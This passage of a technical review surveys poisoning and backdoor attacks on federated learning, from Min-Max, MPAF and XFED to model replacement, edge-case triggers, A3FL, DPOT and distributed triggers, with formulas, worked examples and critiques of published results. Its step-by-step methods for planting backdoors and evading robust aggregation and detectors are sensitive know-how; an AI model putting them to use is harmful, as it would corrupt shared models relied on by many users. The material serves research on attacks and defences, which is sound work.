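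The direction can be the exact opposite of the average update, the opposite sign in every parameter, or the negative of each parameter's standard deviation. The attacker then searches for the largest $\gamma$ that a distance limit allows. For Min-Max, the malicious update can be no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_i \lVert \Delta^{m} - \Delta_i \rVert \le \max_{i,j} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert$$

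Min-Sum limits the total squared distance to the honest updates. It can be no larger than the total for the most isolated honest update:

$$\sum_i \lVert \Delta^{m} - \Delta_i \rVert^2 \le \max_i \sum_j \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

Suppose the attacker controls four clients, whose honest updates would be 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2. The average is 1.05 and the largest gap is 0.3. If the attacker wants to push the parameter down, the lowest update Min-Max allows is 0.9, which is 0.3 below the highest honest update. Min-Sum gives the same limit here. All four clients then submit 0.9, which an honest client could easily have sent.

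The distance limit can make these attacks harmless. *FedReview* (2024) reports that Min-Max and Min-Sum were ineffective in practical federated learning even when the server had no defence. Researchers had usually tested them on updates from only a few steps of local training. After longer training, honest updates can be large compared with the differences between them, which leaves $\gamma$ too small to cancel the honest clients' progress. Suppose the honest update has a length of 1 and the distance limit allows a $\gamma$ of 1.5. Each malicious client then submits a step half as long in the opposite direction. If 20% of clients do this, the average is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, so training continues at 70% of its normal speed. To stop training, each malicious client would have to submit a backward step of length 4.

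Researchers still commonly use both attacks to test defences. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) selects them, along with LIE, as "representative and influential" attacks. If they do too little harm to begin with, surviving them is only weak evidence that a defence works.

### Fake clients with no data

All the attacks so far need several compromised clients that share their honest updates. Fake clients have no real data with which to compute any. Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, designed an attack that needs nothing except the global model. The attacker picks a useless base model $w'$ with the same architecture, for example by setting its parameters at random. In every round, each fake client submits an update that points from the current global model $w_t$ to the base model, multiplied by a large number $\lambda$:

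$$\Delta_t = \lambda\,(w' - w_t)$$

If a parameter is at 2.0 in the global model and 0.5 in the base model, a fake client with $\lambda = 10$ submits −15. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) places MPAF at one end of the range of attacks, as the simplest and the one that requires the least knowledge.

Cao and Gong first considered two other attacks with the same knowledge. One submits random noise, and the other submits a large step in the opposite direction to the global model's last change. Neither had much effect when the server used robust rules such as the trimmed mean. Cao and Gong suspect this is because these attacks push the model in different directions from round to round and partly cancel out, while MPAF always moves it towards the same point. With 10% fake clients, MPAF reduced accuracy on the Purchase shopping records by 32% against the trimmed mean, even though the server knew how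 many fake clients there were and trimmed accordingly. The server could discard every fake value in this test, but only by also discarding honest values from the other end of the range.

Later work on PoisonedFL develops the idea of pushing consistently over many rounds.

### Attackers who never communicate

An attacker who controls many compromised phones usually needs a network to send them orders and let them exchange information, and this network can fail or attract attention. *XFED* studies attackers it calls non-collusive, who exchange no information during training. For example, malware might attack federated learning on each phone it infects without ever contacting anyone. The infected phones all run the same program, so they attack with the same goal and formula, but each has access only to its own data and the global models it receives.

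A lone client cannot calculate how much honest clients differ, so it uses changes in the global model as a substitute. The client trains honestly to get $\phi^b$ and calculates the direction opposite to it:

$$\psi = -\frac{\phi^b}{\lVert \phi^b \rVert}$$

It then looks at the last eight changes in the global model, $\Delta\theta = \theta^{(t)} - \theta^{(t-1)}$. For each parameter, it finds the median change and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance of the changes from that median. A few unusual rounds hardly affect either number. The client combines them into a single scale $\mu$ and submits $\phi^m$:

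$$\mu = \lVert \text{med} + \lambda \cdot \text{mad} \rVert, \qquad \phi^m = \phi^b + \mu\psi$$

The recommended value of $\lambda$ is 4. It comes from a standard test for outliers, which would flag a value more than about 5.2 MADs from the median of normally distributed data.

Suppose the honest result is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, and the scale is 6. The unit vector in the opposite direction is (−0.6, −0.8). The client adds 6 times this vector to the honest result and submits (3 − 3.6, 4 − 4.8) = (−0.6, −0.8), which points the opposite way and has a length of only 1. With a scale of 2, the client would submit (1.8, 2.4), which is shorter than the honest result but points the same way.

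*XFED* defines $\phi^b$ as the client's entire model after training. On that definition, the attack moves every parameter towards zero, whereas it would take a small step backwards if $\phi^b$ were only the change that the client made to the model. For example, if the model has a length of 50 and $\mu$ is 2, the client submits its honest model with every parameter reduced by 4%. This resembles MPAF with a base model of all zeros, except that XFED limits the size of the push. This definition would also help explain why attackers do not need to communicate, because they all start from the same global model and so independently arrive at almost the same direction.

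### Does XFED break almost every defence?

*XFED* reports that only FLTrust, of the rules and defences it tested, effectively mitigated the attack. The table shows its results on handwritten digits (MNIST) with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. A later section considers whether so large a share is plausible. FLAME excludes updates that look like outliers, and FLTrust compares updates with one that the server computes from root data. The attack columns give the impact in percentage points, and a dash means *XFED* did not run the attack.

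| Server's rule | Accuracy without attack | XFED | Fang | Min-Max | Min-Sum | LIE | MPAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 95.02% | 81.43 | 85.22 | 17.70 | 9.39 | 4.98 | 84.92 |
| Median | 94.61% | 12.21 | 14.31 | 11.43 | 12.50 | 8.00 | 5.15 |
| Trimmed mean | 94.69% | 15.19 | 21.27 | 13.64 | 10.97 | 6.91 | 5.55 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.57% | 12.50 | 11.91 | 9.08 | 10.32 | 7.68 | 5.58 |
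| FLAME | 93.33% | 79.24 | – | 34.07 | 14.93 | 11.34 | 3.44 |
| FLTrust | 95.49% | 7.35 | – | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.40 | 4.98 |

XFED broke FLAME, reducing accuracy to 14.1%, where random guessing would get about 10%. It had an impact of 80 to 81 points against three other defences that filter or group updates (Clipped-Clustering, SignGuard and FreqFed). But the median kept 82.4% accuracy, not far below FLTrust's 88.1%. That difference seems too small to count one as a success and the other as a failure, given how much better the median did than FLAME.

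The claim looks stronger on harder tasks. On shopping records, the impact was 36 points against the median and 43 against the trimmed mean; on CIFAR10, it was 26 and 51. Multi-Krum did better than either, limiting the impact to 17 points on the shopping records and 22 on CIFAR10. *XFED* recommends it to operators who have no root data and expect less than 20% of clients to be malicious. Against FLTrust, the impact stayed below nine points on every dataset when the server's root data were balanced, with no class making up more than a tenth. When 90% of the root data came from a single class, the impact on the shopping records rose to 17 points. The results suggest that XFED defeats several defences that accept or reject whole updates, does moderate to severe damage to the median and trimmed mean, and does little to FLTrust if the root data are balanced.

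*XFED* also says that its attack outperforms earlier ones by substantial margins in almost all cases, but on the digits, Fang and colleagues' attack did more harm than *XFED*'s against three of the four rules on which *XFED* ran it. Several of the differences between attacks are too small to mean much. When *XFED* varied how many past changes the attacker remembered, the impact against FLTrust ranged from 1.8 to 7.5 points with no clear pattern, so a gap of one or two points could easily be chance.

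### How can an attacker do more harm by knowing less?

XFED nevertheless did more than twice as much harm to FLAME as Min-Max, whose attacker could see the updates of all 20 compromised clients. An attacker who sees other clients' updates can ignore them and run XFED, so their best attack is always at least as harmful as XFED. The better-informed attacks tested were evidently far from the best possible.

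*XFED* argues that its statistical estimate of a safe scale is more stable than the repeated searches that Fang's attack, Min-Max and Min-Sum use. That may partly explain the difference between the attacks, but they also measure different things. Min-Max measures how far apart the clients' updates are, while XFED measures how far the global model moves between rounds. With the honest updates 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.2, the largest gap between clients is 0.3, and Min-Max can shift the average update by only 0.15. The global model moves by 1.05. If it has been moving steadily by that amount, XFED's scale is about 1.05, seven times Min-Max's shift.

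XFED therefore takes a risk that Min-Max avoids by design, and its advantage should be greatest when the server accepts a large push. The figures mostly fit this. XFED did far more harm than Min-Max against plain averaging, which rejects nothing, but so did the crude MPAF. XFED and Min-Max were within a point of each other against the median, which limits the effect of any value, however large. XFED's advantage against FLAME is surprising, because FLAME should reject updates that are too far from the rest. FLAME evidently accepted much larger pushes than Min-Max attempted, and a better-informed attacker could have found this out by trying a larger $\gamma$.

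LIE may have been at a similar disadvantage. *XFED* describes LIE's shift as at most one standard deviation, whereas Baruch and colleagues used $1.5\sigma$ on the same digits and *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* also uses 1.5. The comparison with FLAME omits Fang and colleagues' attack because it has no version for that defence, but an attacker could still have tried the trimmed-mean version against FLAME.

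Even the definitions of the standard attacks vary. *FedGraM* (2025) defines Min-Sum so that the sum of the malicious update's distances to all honest updates must not exceed the largest distance between two honest updates. No malicious update can meet this limit once there are four or more different honest updates. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* says that Min-Sum maximises the distance to other malicious updates, although in the usual version these are all identical. These may be errors in the writing rather than in the experiments, but they make it harder to know whether two papers reporting Min-Sum results ran the same attack. *SoK* criticises researchers more generally for testing with few attacks and inconsistent settings.

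Two details in *XFED* also call for caution about its exact figures. First, it reports results on clothing images for two neural networks. For Fang's attack, LIE and Min-Max against averaging, the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, eleven of the twelve figures are identical for both networks, and the other differs by only 0.1. Separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the paper may have reused one network's results for the other. Second, making the push much larger, by raising $\lambda$ from 4 to 100, cut the impact against FLAME from 79 points to two, as one would expect if FLAME started rejecting the updates. But it also cut the impact against plain averaging from 81 points to ten, even though averaging accepts every update and a larger push should do at least as much harm.

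Weak baselines cast more doubt on the ranking of the attacks than on the threat. If XFED's own results hold up, attackers with no contact during training can defeat several published defences and ruin the model, even if another attack would do more damage. The same pattern appeared in a simulation closer to a network of phones, in which 10,000 clients trained on shopping records and the server selected 1% of them in each round. When 20% of clients were malicious, the impact was 71 points against FLAME, 45 against the median and three against FLTrust. Against SignGuard, it was 22 points with only 5% of clients malicious.

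## Backdoors planted by one client or a few

One malicious client can be enough to plant a backdoor, whereas untargeted attackers usually control 10% or more of the clients, because honest updates keep undoing the damage. Honest clients rarely have examples with the backdoor's trigger, so their training does little to correct the model's response to it. The attacker's main problem is that averaging dilutes a single client's update until almost nothing of the backdoor is left.

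### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, got around this by scaling up the malicious update. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first backdoor attack on federated learning. The attacker trains a complete model $X$ that does the normal task well and also responds to the trigger. It then works out which update would turn the global model into $X$. If the server averages $m$ equally weighted clients, one of them malicious, the new global model is

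$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\Big(\Delta_{\text{mal}} + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big)$$

Setting $w_{t+1}$ equal to $X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = m\,(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k$$

The attacker cannot see the honest updates, but late in training they mostly reflect quirks of each client's data and roughly cancel out. The attacker therefore ignores them and submits $m(X - w_t)$.

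With ten clients, this is the calculation from the earlier example, where a client with a tenth of the weight submitted an update of 30 to move a parameter from 2 to 5. Doing this for every parameter replaces the whole model in one round.

The calculation depends on how many clients the server averages, how much of the average it applies, and how close training is to convergence. If the server averaged twenty clients instead of ten, a submission of 30 would move the parameter only to 3.5. If it averaged ten but applied only a tenth of the average, the attacker would have to submit 300 for the same effect. If training had just begun and each honest client raised the parameter by 1, the parameter would move to 2 + (30 + 9)/10 = 5.9.

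In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) say that model replacement requires near-perfect knowledge of such numbers, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments suggest that it tolerates some error. In a word-prediction test where the correct multiplier was 100, smaller multipliers still planted the backdoor fairly well, and larger ones did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. An attacker who doesn't know the correct multiplier can also try a larger one each round and check whether the backdoor works in the next global model. But that takes several rounds, and a phone may take part in only one.

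### How well model replacement worked

Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 image classifier with 100 clients, ten of them selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. The malicious client put 20 such images in each batch of 64 and filled the rest with correctly labeled ones, so that its model would still do the normal task. One malicious client in one round raised the attack success rate (ASR) to almost 100%, with no loss of accuracy on the main task. Data poisoning alone failed to plant the backdoor in a single round. The 1,000 test images were rotated and cropped versions of three photographs, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat other green cars.

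The word-prediction test used posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 users selected per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a sentence such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". With model replacement, controlling 0.01% of the users, or about eight, was enough for an average ASR of 50% over 100 rounds. The paper's introduction puts the number of users a data-poisoning attacker would need at 400, but its results section puts it at 2.5% of users, or about 2,000. Even the lower figure is fifty times the number needed for model replacement.

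Scaling does not always help the attacker this much. In *Curse or Redemption?* (2021), multiplying the malicious model's weights by five and by ten raised the attack success rate only slightly and lowered accuracy.

A scaled update is also conspicuous. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) notes that norm clipping, which shrinks oversized updates, can stop an attacker who scales without restraint. To avoid detection, Bagdasaryan and colleagues added a penalty to the malicious client's training objective:

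$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the error on both the normal task and the backdoor, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the model would look to the server's detector, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The attacker has to know what the detector measures. Against Krum, the attacker does not need to scale its update, because Krum adopts one client's model whole. It only has to submit a backdoored model that stays close to the current global one.

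### Edge-case backdoors

Wang and colleagues made backdoors from rare inputs. They collected photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which do not appear in CIFAR10, and labeled them "truck". For a digit classifier, they took sevens from old Swedish church records and labeled them "1". For a classifier of tweet sentiment, they labeled positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The rare subject or handwriting is the trigger, so the attacker does not have to add a pattern to the inputs.

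Formally, a set of examples is $p$-edge-case if each input has a probability of at most $p$ under the distribution of ordinary data, for some small $p$ greater than zero. Wang and colleagues exclude inputs with zero probability because a detector can recognise these more easily. To check that an input is rare but possible, the attacker can run ordinary examples through the model, fit a distribution to the outputs of its second-to-last layer, and see how probable the new input's output is under that distribution. This requires the global model and some ordinary data, both of which a compromised client has.

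In the simplest version of the attack, data poisoning, the client mixes edge cases with ordinary examples and trains as instructed. Edge cases should make up more than half of the mixture, but a dataset made only of edge cases works poorly. A client that also controls its training program can keep its update small by pulling its model back whenever the model moves too far from the global one. It can then add model replacement if it knows how much data the selected clients hold in total.

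Wang and colleagues tested five tasks with 200 to 80,000 clients and report that the backdoors took hold when only 0.5% to 1% of clients were malicious. With a smaller share, the attack took longer but still worked if training went on long enough. The attack was weaker when honest clients held some of the rare images with correct labels, but it was still fairly strong when they held half of them.

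In the tests against defences, one malicious client attacked once every ten rounds. Krum and Multi-Krum mostly blocked the data-poisoning version of the attack on images, because training on the edge cases produced unusually large updates. The version that kept its updates small got past both rules, as well as norm clipping, a geometric median and added noise. Krum made this version more effective by discarding honest updates while accepting the malicious one.

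The same experiments show why a server can't simply reject everything unusual. When Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labeled images of Southwest planes, Krum never selected an update from any of them, so the defense that blocked the attacker also kept the model from learning the correct label for those planes.

### Are these backdoors hard to detect?

Wang and colleagues also argue from theory that backdoors are hard to prevent and detect. They start from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a trained model. Their theorem states that if slight alterations to the rare inputs can fool a model, then a small change to the weights of one layer can make the model give the same wrong answers on the unaltered inputs, without affecting its answers on ordinary data.

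Suppose ordinary inputs activate only the first of a layer's two units, and a rare input activates only the second. The attacker can change the weights on the second unit without affecting any ordinary input. In general, the size of the necessary change is at most

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the alterations, $k$ is the number of rare examples, and $\rho$ is small when the activations of different examples nearly overlap. Rare inputs help the attacker because their activations tend to differ from those of ordinary inputs.

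The theorem requires the activations of all the examples, ordinary and rare, to be linearly independent. This is possible only if the layer has at least as many units as there are examples, which means more than 50,000 units if the ordinary examples are all of CIFAR10's training images. The theorem therefore explains how a backdoor can exist, but it does not prove that a typical image classifier has one.

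Their argument about detection assumes that a defender has the trained network and a function that gives the correct answer for every input. Even then, deciding whether the network ever disagrees with that function is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case. The proof encodes a logic puzzle in a network, so that finding an input on which the two disagree would solve the puzzle. But this result concerns the worst case, and a server only needs to catch the backdoors that attackers plant, not rule out every possible disagreement. It may be able to examine updates as well as the finished model.

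Wang and colleagues also argue that a backdoor can evade detectors that search by following gradients. Their proof sketch uses a network that outputs zero unless an image's average brightness exceeds a threshold. Below the threshold the output is flat, so a search that starts there has no gradient to follow. The sketch sets the threshold at half of full brightness, which is probably a slip, because random images exceed it half the time. With a threshold of three quarters and 784 random pixels, the probability of exceeding it is below one in $10^{42}$, and the argument works. Because the network is built by hand and the images are random noise, the argument proves only that backdoors that this kind of search cannot detect are possible.

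### Choosing a trigger that suits the model

An attacker willing to add a pattern to its inputs can choose one that already moves the model's output partway towards the target class. A client selected for a training round has the global model's parameters, so it can calculate how changing each pixel would affect the output and adjust the pattern accordingly. But the server will change the model after the client submits its update, so a trigger that works on the client's copy may fail on the next global model.

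Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, addressed this by preparing for an unfavourable change. The attacker cannot predict the next global model because it sees neither the other clients' data nor the server's rule. It makes a second copy of the global model and trains that copy to ignore the trigger, by showing it images with the trigger and their correct labels. It then looks for a trigger $\delta$ that works on both copies:

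$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde y;\, w_t) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}(x \oplus \delta,\, \tilde y;\, w'_t)$$

Here $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the trigger, $\tilde y$ is the target class, $w_t$ is the global model, $w'_t$ is a copy trained to ignore the trigger, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to the copy. The attacker alternates between improving the trigger and retraining the copy to ignore it, then poisons the client's data with the trigger and trains on them. Zhang, Jia and colleagues report that A3FL did up to ten times better than four earlier attacks in the standard set-up of 100 clients with ten selected per round.

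Zhang, Gong and Reiter (2024), in *Concealing Backdoor Model Updates in Federated Learning by Trigger-Optimized Data Poisoning*, designed DPOT for clients whose hardware guarantees that the training program runs unaltered. The attacker can change only the data. In each round, it goes through these steps:

1. It pools the malicious clients' images and labels them all with the target class.
2. It calculates which pixels most affect the global model's error on these labels, and picks the top few. On CIFAR10, it picks 25 of 1,024.
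3. It adjusts the values of those pixels over ten steps to lower the error.
4. It adds the resulting trigger to half of each malicious client's data, with the target label, and lets training run normally.

The poisoned data barely alter the update because training changes a model in proportion to its error. If the model already gives the target label to images with the trigger, there is little error left to correct. With a share $\alpha$ of the data poisoned, the client's gradient is

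$$G_{\text{mal}} = (1-\alpha)\,G_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\,G_{\text{trigger}}$$

If the trigger worked perfectly, $G_{\text{trigger}}$ would be zero. The malicious gradient would then point in the same direction as the clean one, so a defence that compares directions would not detect it. Zhang, Gong and Reiter prove a version of this for linear regression and rely on experiments for neural networks.

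### How much of the success comes from poisoning?

A trigger that suits the model well enough to hide the poisoning will also fool an unpoisoned model. Zhang, Gong and Reiter measured this by running the same trigger search while every client trained honestly. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on CIFAR10. In the poisoned runs, two of 50 clients were malicious and all clients took part in every round. FLAIR, one of the defences, judges clients by whether the signs of their updates match those of the previous change to the global model.

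| Server's rule | Fixed trigger, with poisoning | DPOT trigger, no poisoning | DPOT trigger, with poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 56% | 100% |
| Median | 81% | 57% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 95% | 56% | 100% |
| FLAIR | 15% | 54% | 62% |
| FLAME | 19% | 28% | 60% |

Under FLAIR, poisoning added only eight points to the trigger's ASR on a clean model. Under the median, it added 43 points, but a fixed trigger also did well. The results under FLAME are the strongest evidence that DPOT works as a poisoning attack, since poisoning doubled the ASR and a fixed trigger mostly failed.

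The distinction matters because an attacker who can add 25 pixels to an image at test time may not need to interfere with training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this point about pixel patterns in general, so they preferred triggers that occur in unaltered inputs. To use a green car or a Southwest plane as the trigger, the attacker has to change the model.

### Results under common conditions

These studies used different shares of malicious clients, datasets and stages of training, so their success rates are hard to compare. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested many of the attacks in one framework. The attacker controlled 10% of the clients, far more than a few, and the attacks started after the model had converged. In the edge-case and A3FL tests, malicious clients attacked whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds, and the ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds.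 In the model-replacement test, they attacked in only one round, using a fixed pattern as the trigger. The table gives results for CIFAR10, and a dash means no reported result.

| Server's rule | Model replacement | Edge-case | A3FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 46.6% | 96.9% |
| Median | 49.8% | 50.7% | 98.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 57.3% | 100.0% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 32.5% | 31.9% |
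| Multi-Krum | – | 35.4% | 60.5% |
| FLAME | – | 58.0% | 99.6% |
| Indicator | – | 24.4% | 17.2% |

Model replacement still works almost perfectly against plain averaging, but the trimmed mean stops it. Clients using edge-case or A3FL attacks submit updates closer to normal size, and neither the median nor the trimmed mean reduces their success.

Dao and colleagues conclude that A3FL defeats every detector they tried, but Indicator, which looks for backdoored updates, held it to 17.2%. However, Indicator also flagged about seven honest updates for every malicious one. Multi-Krum's figures somewhat overstate its performance because the server knew how many malicious updates to expect in each round.

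The ranking also depends on the data. On handwritten characters, the edge-case attack reached 91.6% against plain averaging and 96.5% against Krum, while A3FL reached 60.1% and 3.4%. Dao and colleagues suggest that small grayscale images make it harder to design an effective trigger. Model replacement reached only 0.6% against Krum on these data, so its success against Krum on CIFAR10 may not be typical.

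A3FL's effectiveness is harder to assess because published results conflict. Dao and colleagues found that its published code let the poisoned images take pixel values that real images cannot have, and that correcting this weakened the attack significantly. In their tests, it still beat a fixed trigger against plain averaging by 96.9% to 58.2%. Zhang, Gong and Reiter found the reverse, with A3FL reaching 48.9% and a fixed trigger 100%. Their attack began in the first round of training, when the model was changing quickly, whereas Dao and colleagues attacked a converged model. This may explain part of the difference, but no experiment in either paper isolates the effect of timing. Dao and colleagues report no results for DPOT, whose figures come from its designers' own tests.

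## Splitting a backdoor among several clients

An attacker who controls several clients can train them all on the same trigger or divide the trigger among them. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distributed backdoor attack (DBA), in which each malicious client trains on one piece of a pattern and the attacker later activates the backdoor with the whole pattern. The paper reported that DBA was stronger, lasted longer and was harder to detect than an attack by one client with the whole pattern. Researchers now routinely use DBA to test defences, but experiments from November 2026 suggest that most of its advantage came from using four attackers instead of one.

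### How DBA works

On CIFAR10, the trigger was four white bars near the top left corner of the image, each six pixels wide and one pixel high. Each of four malicious clients added a different bar to five of the 64 images in every training batch and labeled those five "bird". No client trained on all four bars together, yet the global model responded more strongly to all four than to any one of them. The clients have to agree beforehand which piece of the trigger each will use, but like XFED's attackers they do not need to communicate during training or see anyone else's updates.

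The same idea works on data other than images. Xie and colleagues attacked a model that predicts loan status, using six fields that had little influence on its predictions, such as the number of bankruptcies on public record. Three malicious clients each set a different pair of these fields slightly above their usual maximum.

Xie and colleagues tested two versions of the attack. In the first, all four attackers took part in every round, which is unlikely in practice. A server that picks ten of 100 clients at random would pick all four attackers only about once in 18,700 rounds. In the second version, each attacker submitted one poisoned update, scaled up by a factor of as much as 100, as in model replacement. Several such updates in the same round ruined the model, so the attackers took turns. On handwritten digits, they submitted their updates in rounds 12, 14, 16 and 18, and the single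 attacker used for comparison submitted its update in round 18.

### Why splitting seemed to help

In the first version, DBA had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than the single attacker on all four datasets. In the second, DBA still had an ASR of 89% on the digit dataset 50 rounds after the attack, compared with 21% for the single attacker.

Xie and colleagues also tested DBA against two robust rules. RFA replaces the average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. FoolsGold gives less weight to clients whose updates keep resembling each other, because attackers with a common goal tend to send similar updates. After 30 rounds of training on the digits, DBA had an ASR of 92% under FoolsGold, while the single attacker had 3%.

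One explanation is that a client has to change its model less to learn one bar than to learn four. On the digits, the DBA clients' updates were on average 1.0 to 1.5 units from the geometric median, compared with 2.6 for the single attacker, although the distances varied a lot. Xie and colleagues also made heatmaps of the parts of an image that the model relied on. When they added one bar to a picture of a four, the model did not rely on the bar and still classified the image as a 4. With all four bars, it relied mainly on the corner containing them and classified the image as a 2, the attacker's target.

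DBA's success against FoolsGold has a different explanation. On the digits, FoolsGold gave each DBA client a weight of about 1, the same as the single attacker, so the four together had about four times its weight. Xie and colleagues attribute DBA's success to this larger total. But the advantage comes from having four clients, and four clients with the full trigger might have had it too, unless FoolsGold had reduced their weights because their updates were similar.

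### Overlapping pieces

Under DBA, the model never trains on two pieces together, so it first meets the combination when the attacker uses the backdoor. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Threats*, tried to narrow this gap with the full combination backdoor attack (FCBA). They cut the trigger into pieces and assigned every possible combination to a different client, leaving out only the empty combination and the full trigger. Four pieces give four single pieces, six pairs and four triples, so the attack needs 14 clients. In general, $m$ pieces need

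$$M = 2^m - 2$$

clients, which makes the attack expensive for larger $m$. Five pieces would already take 30 clients.

Each malicious client submitted one scaled-up update. The table shows the ASR 120 rounds after the attack.

| Dataset | DBA | FCBA |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 64.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR10 | 70.7% | 79.5% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 1.0% | 57.8% |

Liu and colleagues kept the total number of altered pixels about the same for both attacks, but FCBA used 14 malicious clients and DBA used four. The improvement could therefore come from the overlapping pieces, the ten extra clients or both.

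### Sharing a model instead of a trigger

Malicious clients can also cooperate without splitting anything. In CollaPois, an attack by Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, the attacker pools the data of its compromised clients, adds a trigger to some of it and trains a complete backdoored model $X$. It then gives $X$ to every compromised client. Whenever the server selects one of them, that client submits

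$$\Delta = \psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where $w_t$ is the current global model and $\psi$ is a random number no greater than 1. Suppose a parameter is at 2 in the global model and 5 in $X$. A client that draws $\psi = 0.5$ submits 1.5. If the server averages ten updates and the other nine cancel out, the parameter moves to 2.15, and later malicious updates bring it closer to 5. The random factor helps to conceal $X$. Without it, a server could recover the backdoored model by adding the malicious update to the global model.

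This is MPAF's formula with a small multiplier and a target model that works normally except on inputs containing the trigger. When clients' data differ a lot, honest updates point in many directions and partly cancel, whereas the malicious ones all point towards $X$. Lai and colleagues therefore argue that the attack needs fewer compromised clients as the honest clients' data become more varied. They report that compromising 0.5% of clients was enough to backdoor the models of 15% of honest clients with an ASR above 70%, even with robust training. They count affected clients because, in personalised federated learning, an average over all clients can hide severe harm to a minority.

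### Four attackers against one

Xie and colleagues tried to compare DBA fairly with a single attacker by matching the number of altered pixels. On the digits, the single attacker adds the full 16-pixel trigger to 20 images per batch, altering 320 pixels. Four DBA clients each add a four-pixel bar to 20 images, also altering 320 pixels in total. But the four clients together poison 80 images instead of 20 and submit four malicious updates instead of one.

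In an appendix, Xie and colleagues let the single attacker submit four updates, with a quarter as many poisoned images in each batch. DBA did better on the digits and the loans, but the single attacker did better on CIFAR10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger set of photographs. They did not consider this test entirely fair either, because one client attacked four times while each DBA client attacked once. When they instead gave the single attacker a quarter of its data for each update, DBA still lasted longer.

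In the preprint *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together, to see whether later work had settled the matter. (SoK stands for "systematisation of knowledge", and this paper is not the 2025 benchmark study *SoK*.) None of the studies compared a split trigger with the full trigger on the same attackers, and twelve did not report how much of the backdoor remained after the attackers stopped. Dao and colleagues' BackFed came closer to that comparison by giving the two kinds of attack equal shares of malicious clients, and it found the split attack weaker.

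Lian and colleagues then ran the missing comparison by repeating the same training with one attacker using the full trigger, four attackers using the full trigger, and four attackers using one piece each. Within each repetition, the clients, their data and the order in which the server selected them stayed the same. Comparing one attacker with four that use the full trigger therefore measures the effect of adding attackers. Comparing those four with the four that use pieces measures the effect of splitting the trigger, because both groups submit the same number of updates and poison the same images.

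In the main setting, 100 clients held non-IID data and the server picked ten at random in each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, so the server would select each attacker about 20 times, for a total of about 80 selections with four attackers. The attackers did not scale up their updates. After they left, honest clients trained for another 100 rounds. The table shows the average ASR over five repetitions without any defence. The first figure in each cell is from the end of the attack, and the second from 100 rounds later.

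| Data and network | One attacker, full trigger | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, simple network | 87% → 82% | 99% → 98% | 100% → 100% |
| Digits, convolutional network | 42% → 18% | 92% → 67% | 36% → 29% |
| Clothing, simple network | 64% → 62% | 98% → 96% | 99% → 98% |
| Clothing, convolutional network | 30% → 19% | 94% → 79% | 41% → 25% |
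| CIFAR10, ResNet-18 | 52% → 17% | 87% → 53% | 86% → 44% |
| CIFAR10, VGG-11 | 46% → 24% | 81% → 61% | 75% → 44% |

Adding attackers raised the ASR in every repetition of every comparison. The average gain across repetitions ranged from 7.5 to 64.6 percentage points with four attackers, and reached 83.4 points in a later test with 14. The gains were smallest where a single attacker already did well.

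Splitting had no such consistent benefit. On CIFAR10, the pieces at first did about as well as the full trigger or slightly worse, and the backdoor then faded faster. On the small convolutional networks, the pieces did up to 56 points worse than the full trigger, mostly because Lian and colleagues had chosen how long malicious clients train to suit the full trigger, and two passes over the data were often too few for the pieces. When they tried two, four and six passes with both methods, six worked best for both, and the pieces then did one to nine points better than the full trigger. Wherever the two methods had the same opportunity for tuning, the effect of splitting ranged from −16.5 to +18.5 points, and the highest figures came from a different arrangement of the pieces.

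An image with one piece of the trigger also has only a quarter of the trigger's pixels. To equalise the total number of trigger pixels, Lian and colleagues had the full-trigger attackers poison a quarter as many images. Neither method then consistently outperformed the other with DBA's arrangement of the bars.

Lian and colleagues planned 510 of the study's 875 training runs from the start, and 20 of those 510 failed to finish. They added the other 365 after they knew the main results and describe them as exploratory. All the runs used pixel patterns on image classifiers, mostly with federated averaging, so the study did not test DBA's split loan records, text triggers or attacks such as CollaPois.

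### Repeating DBA and FCBA with equal numbers

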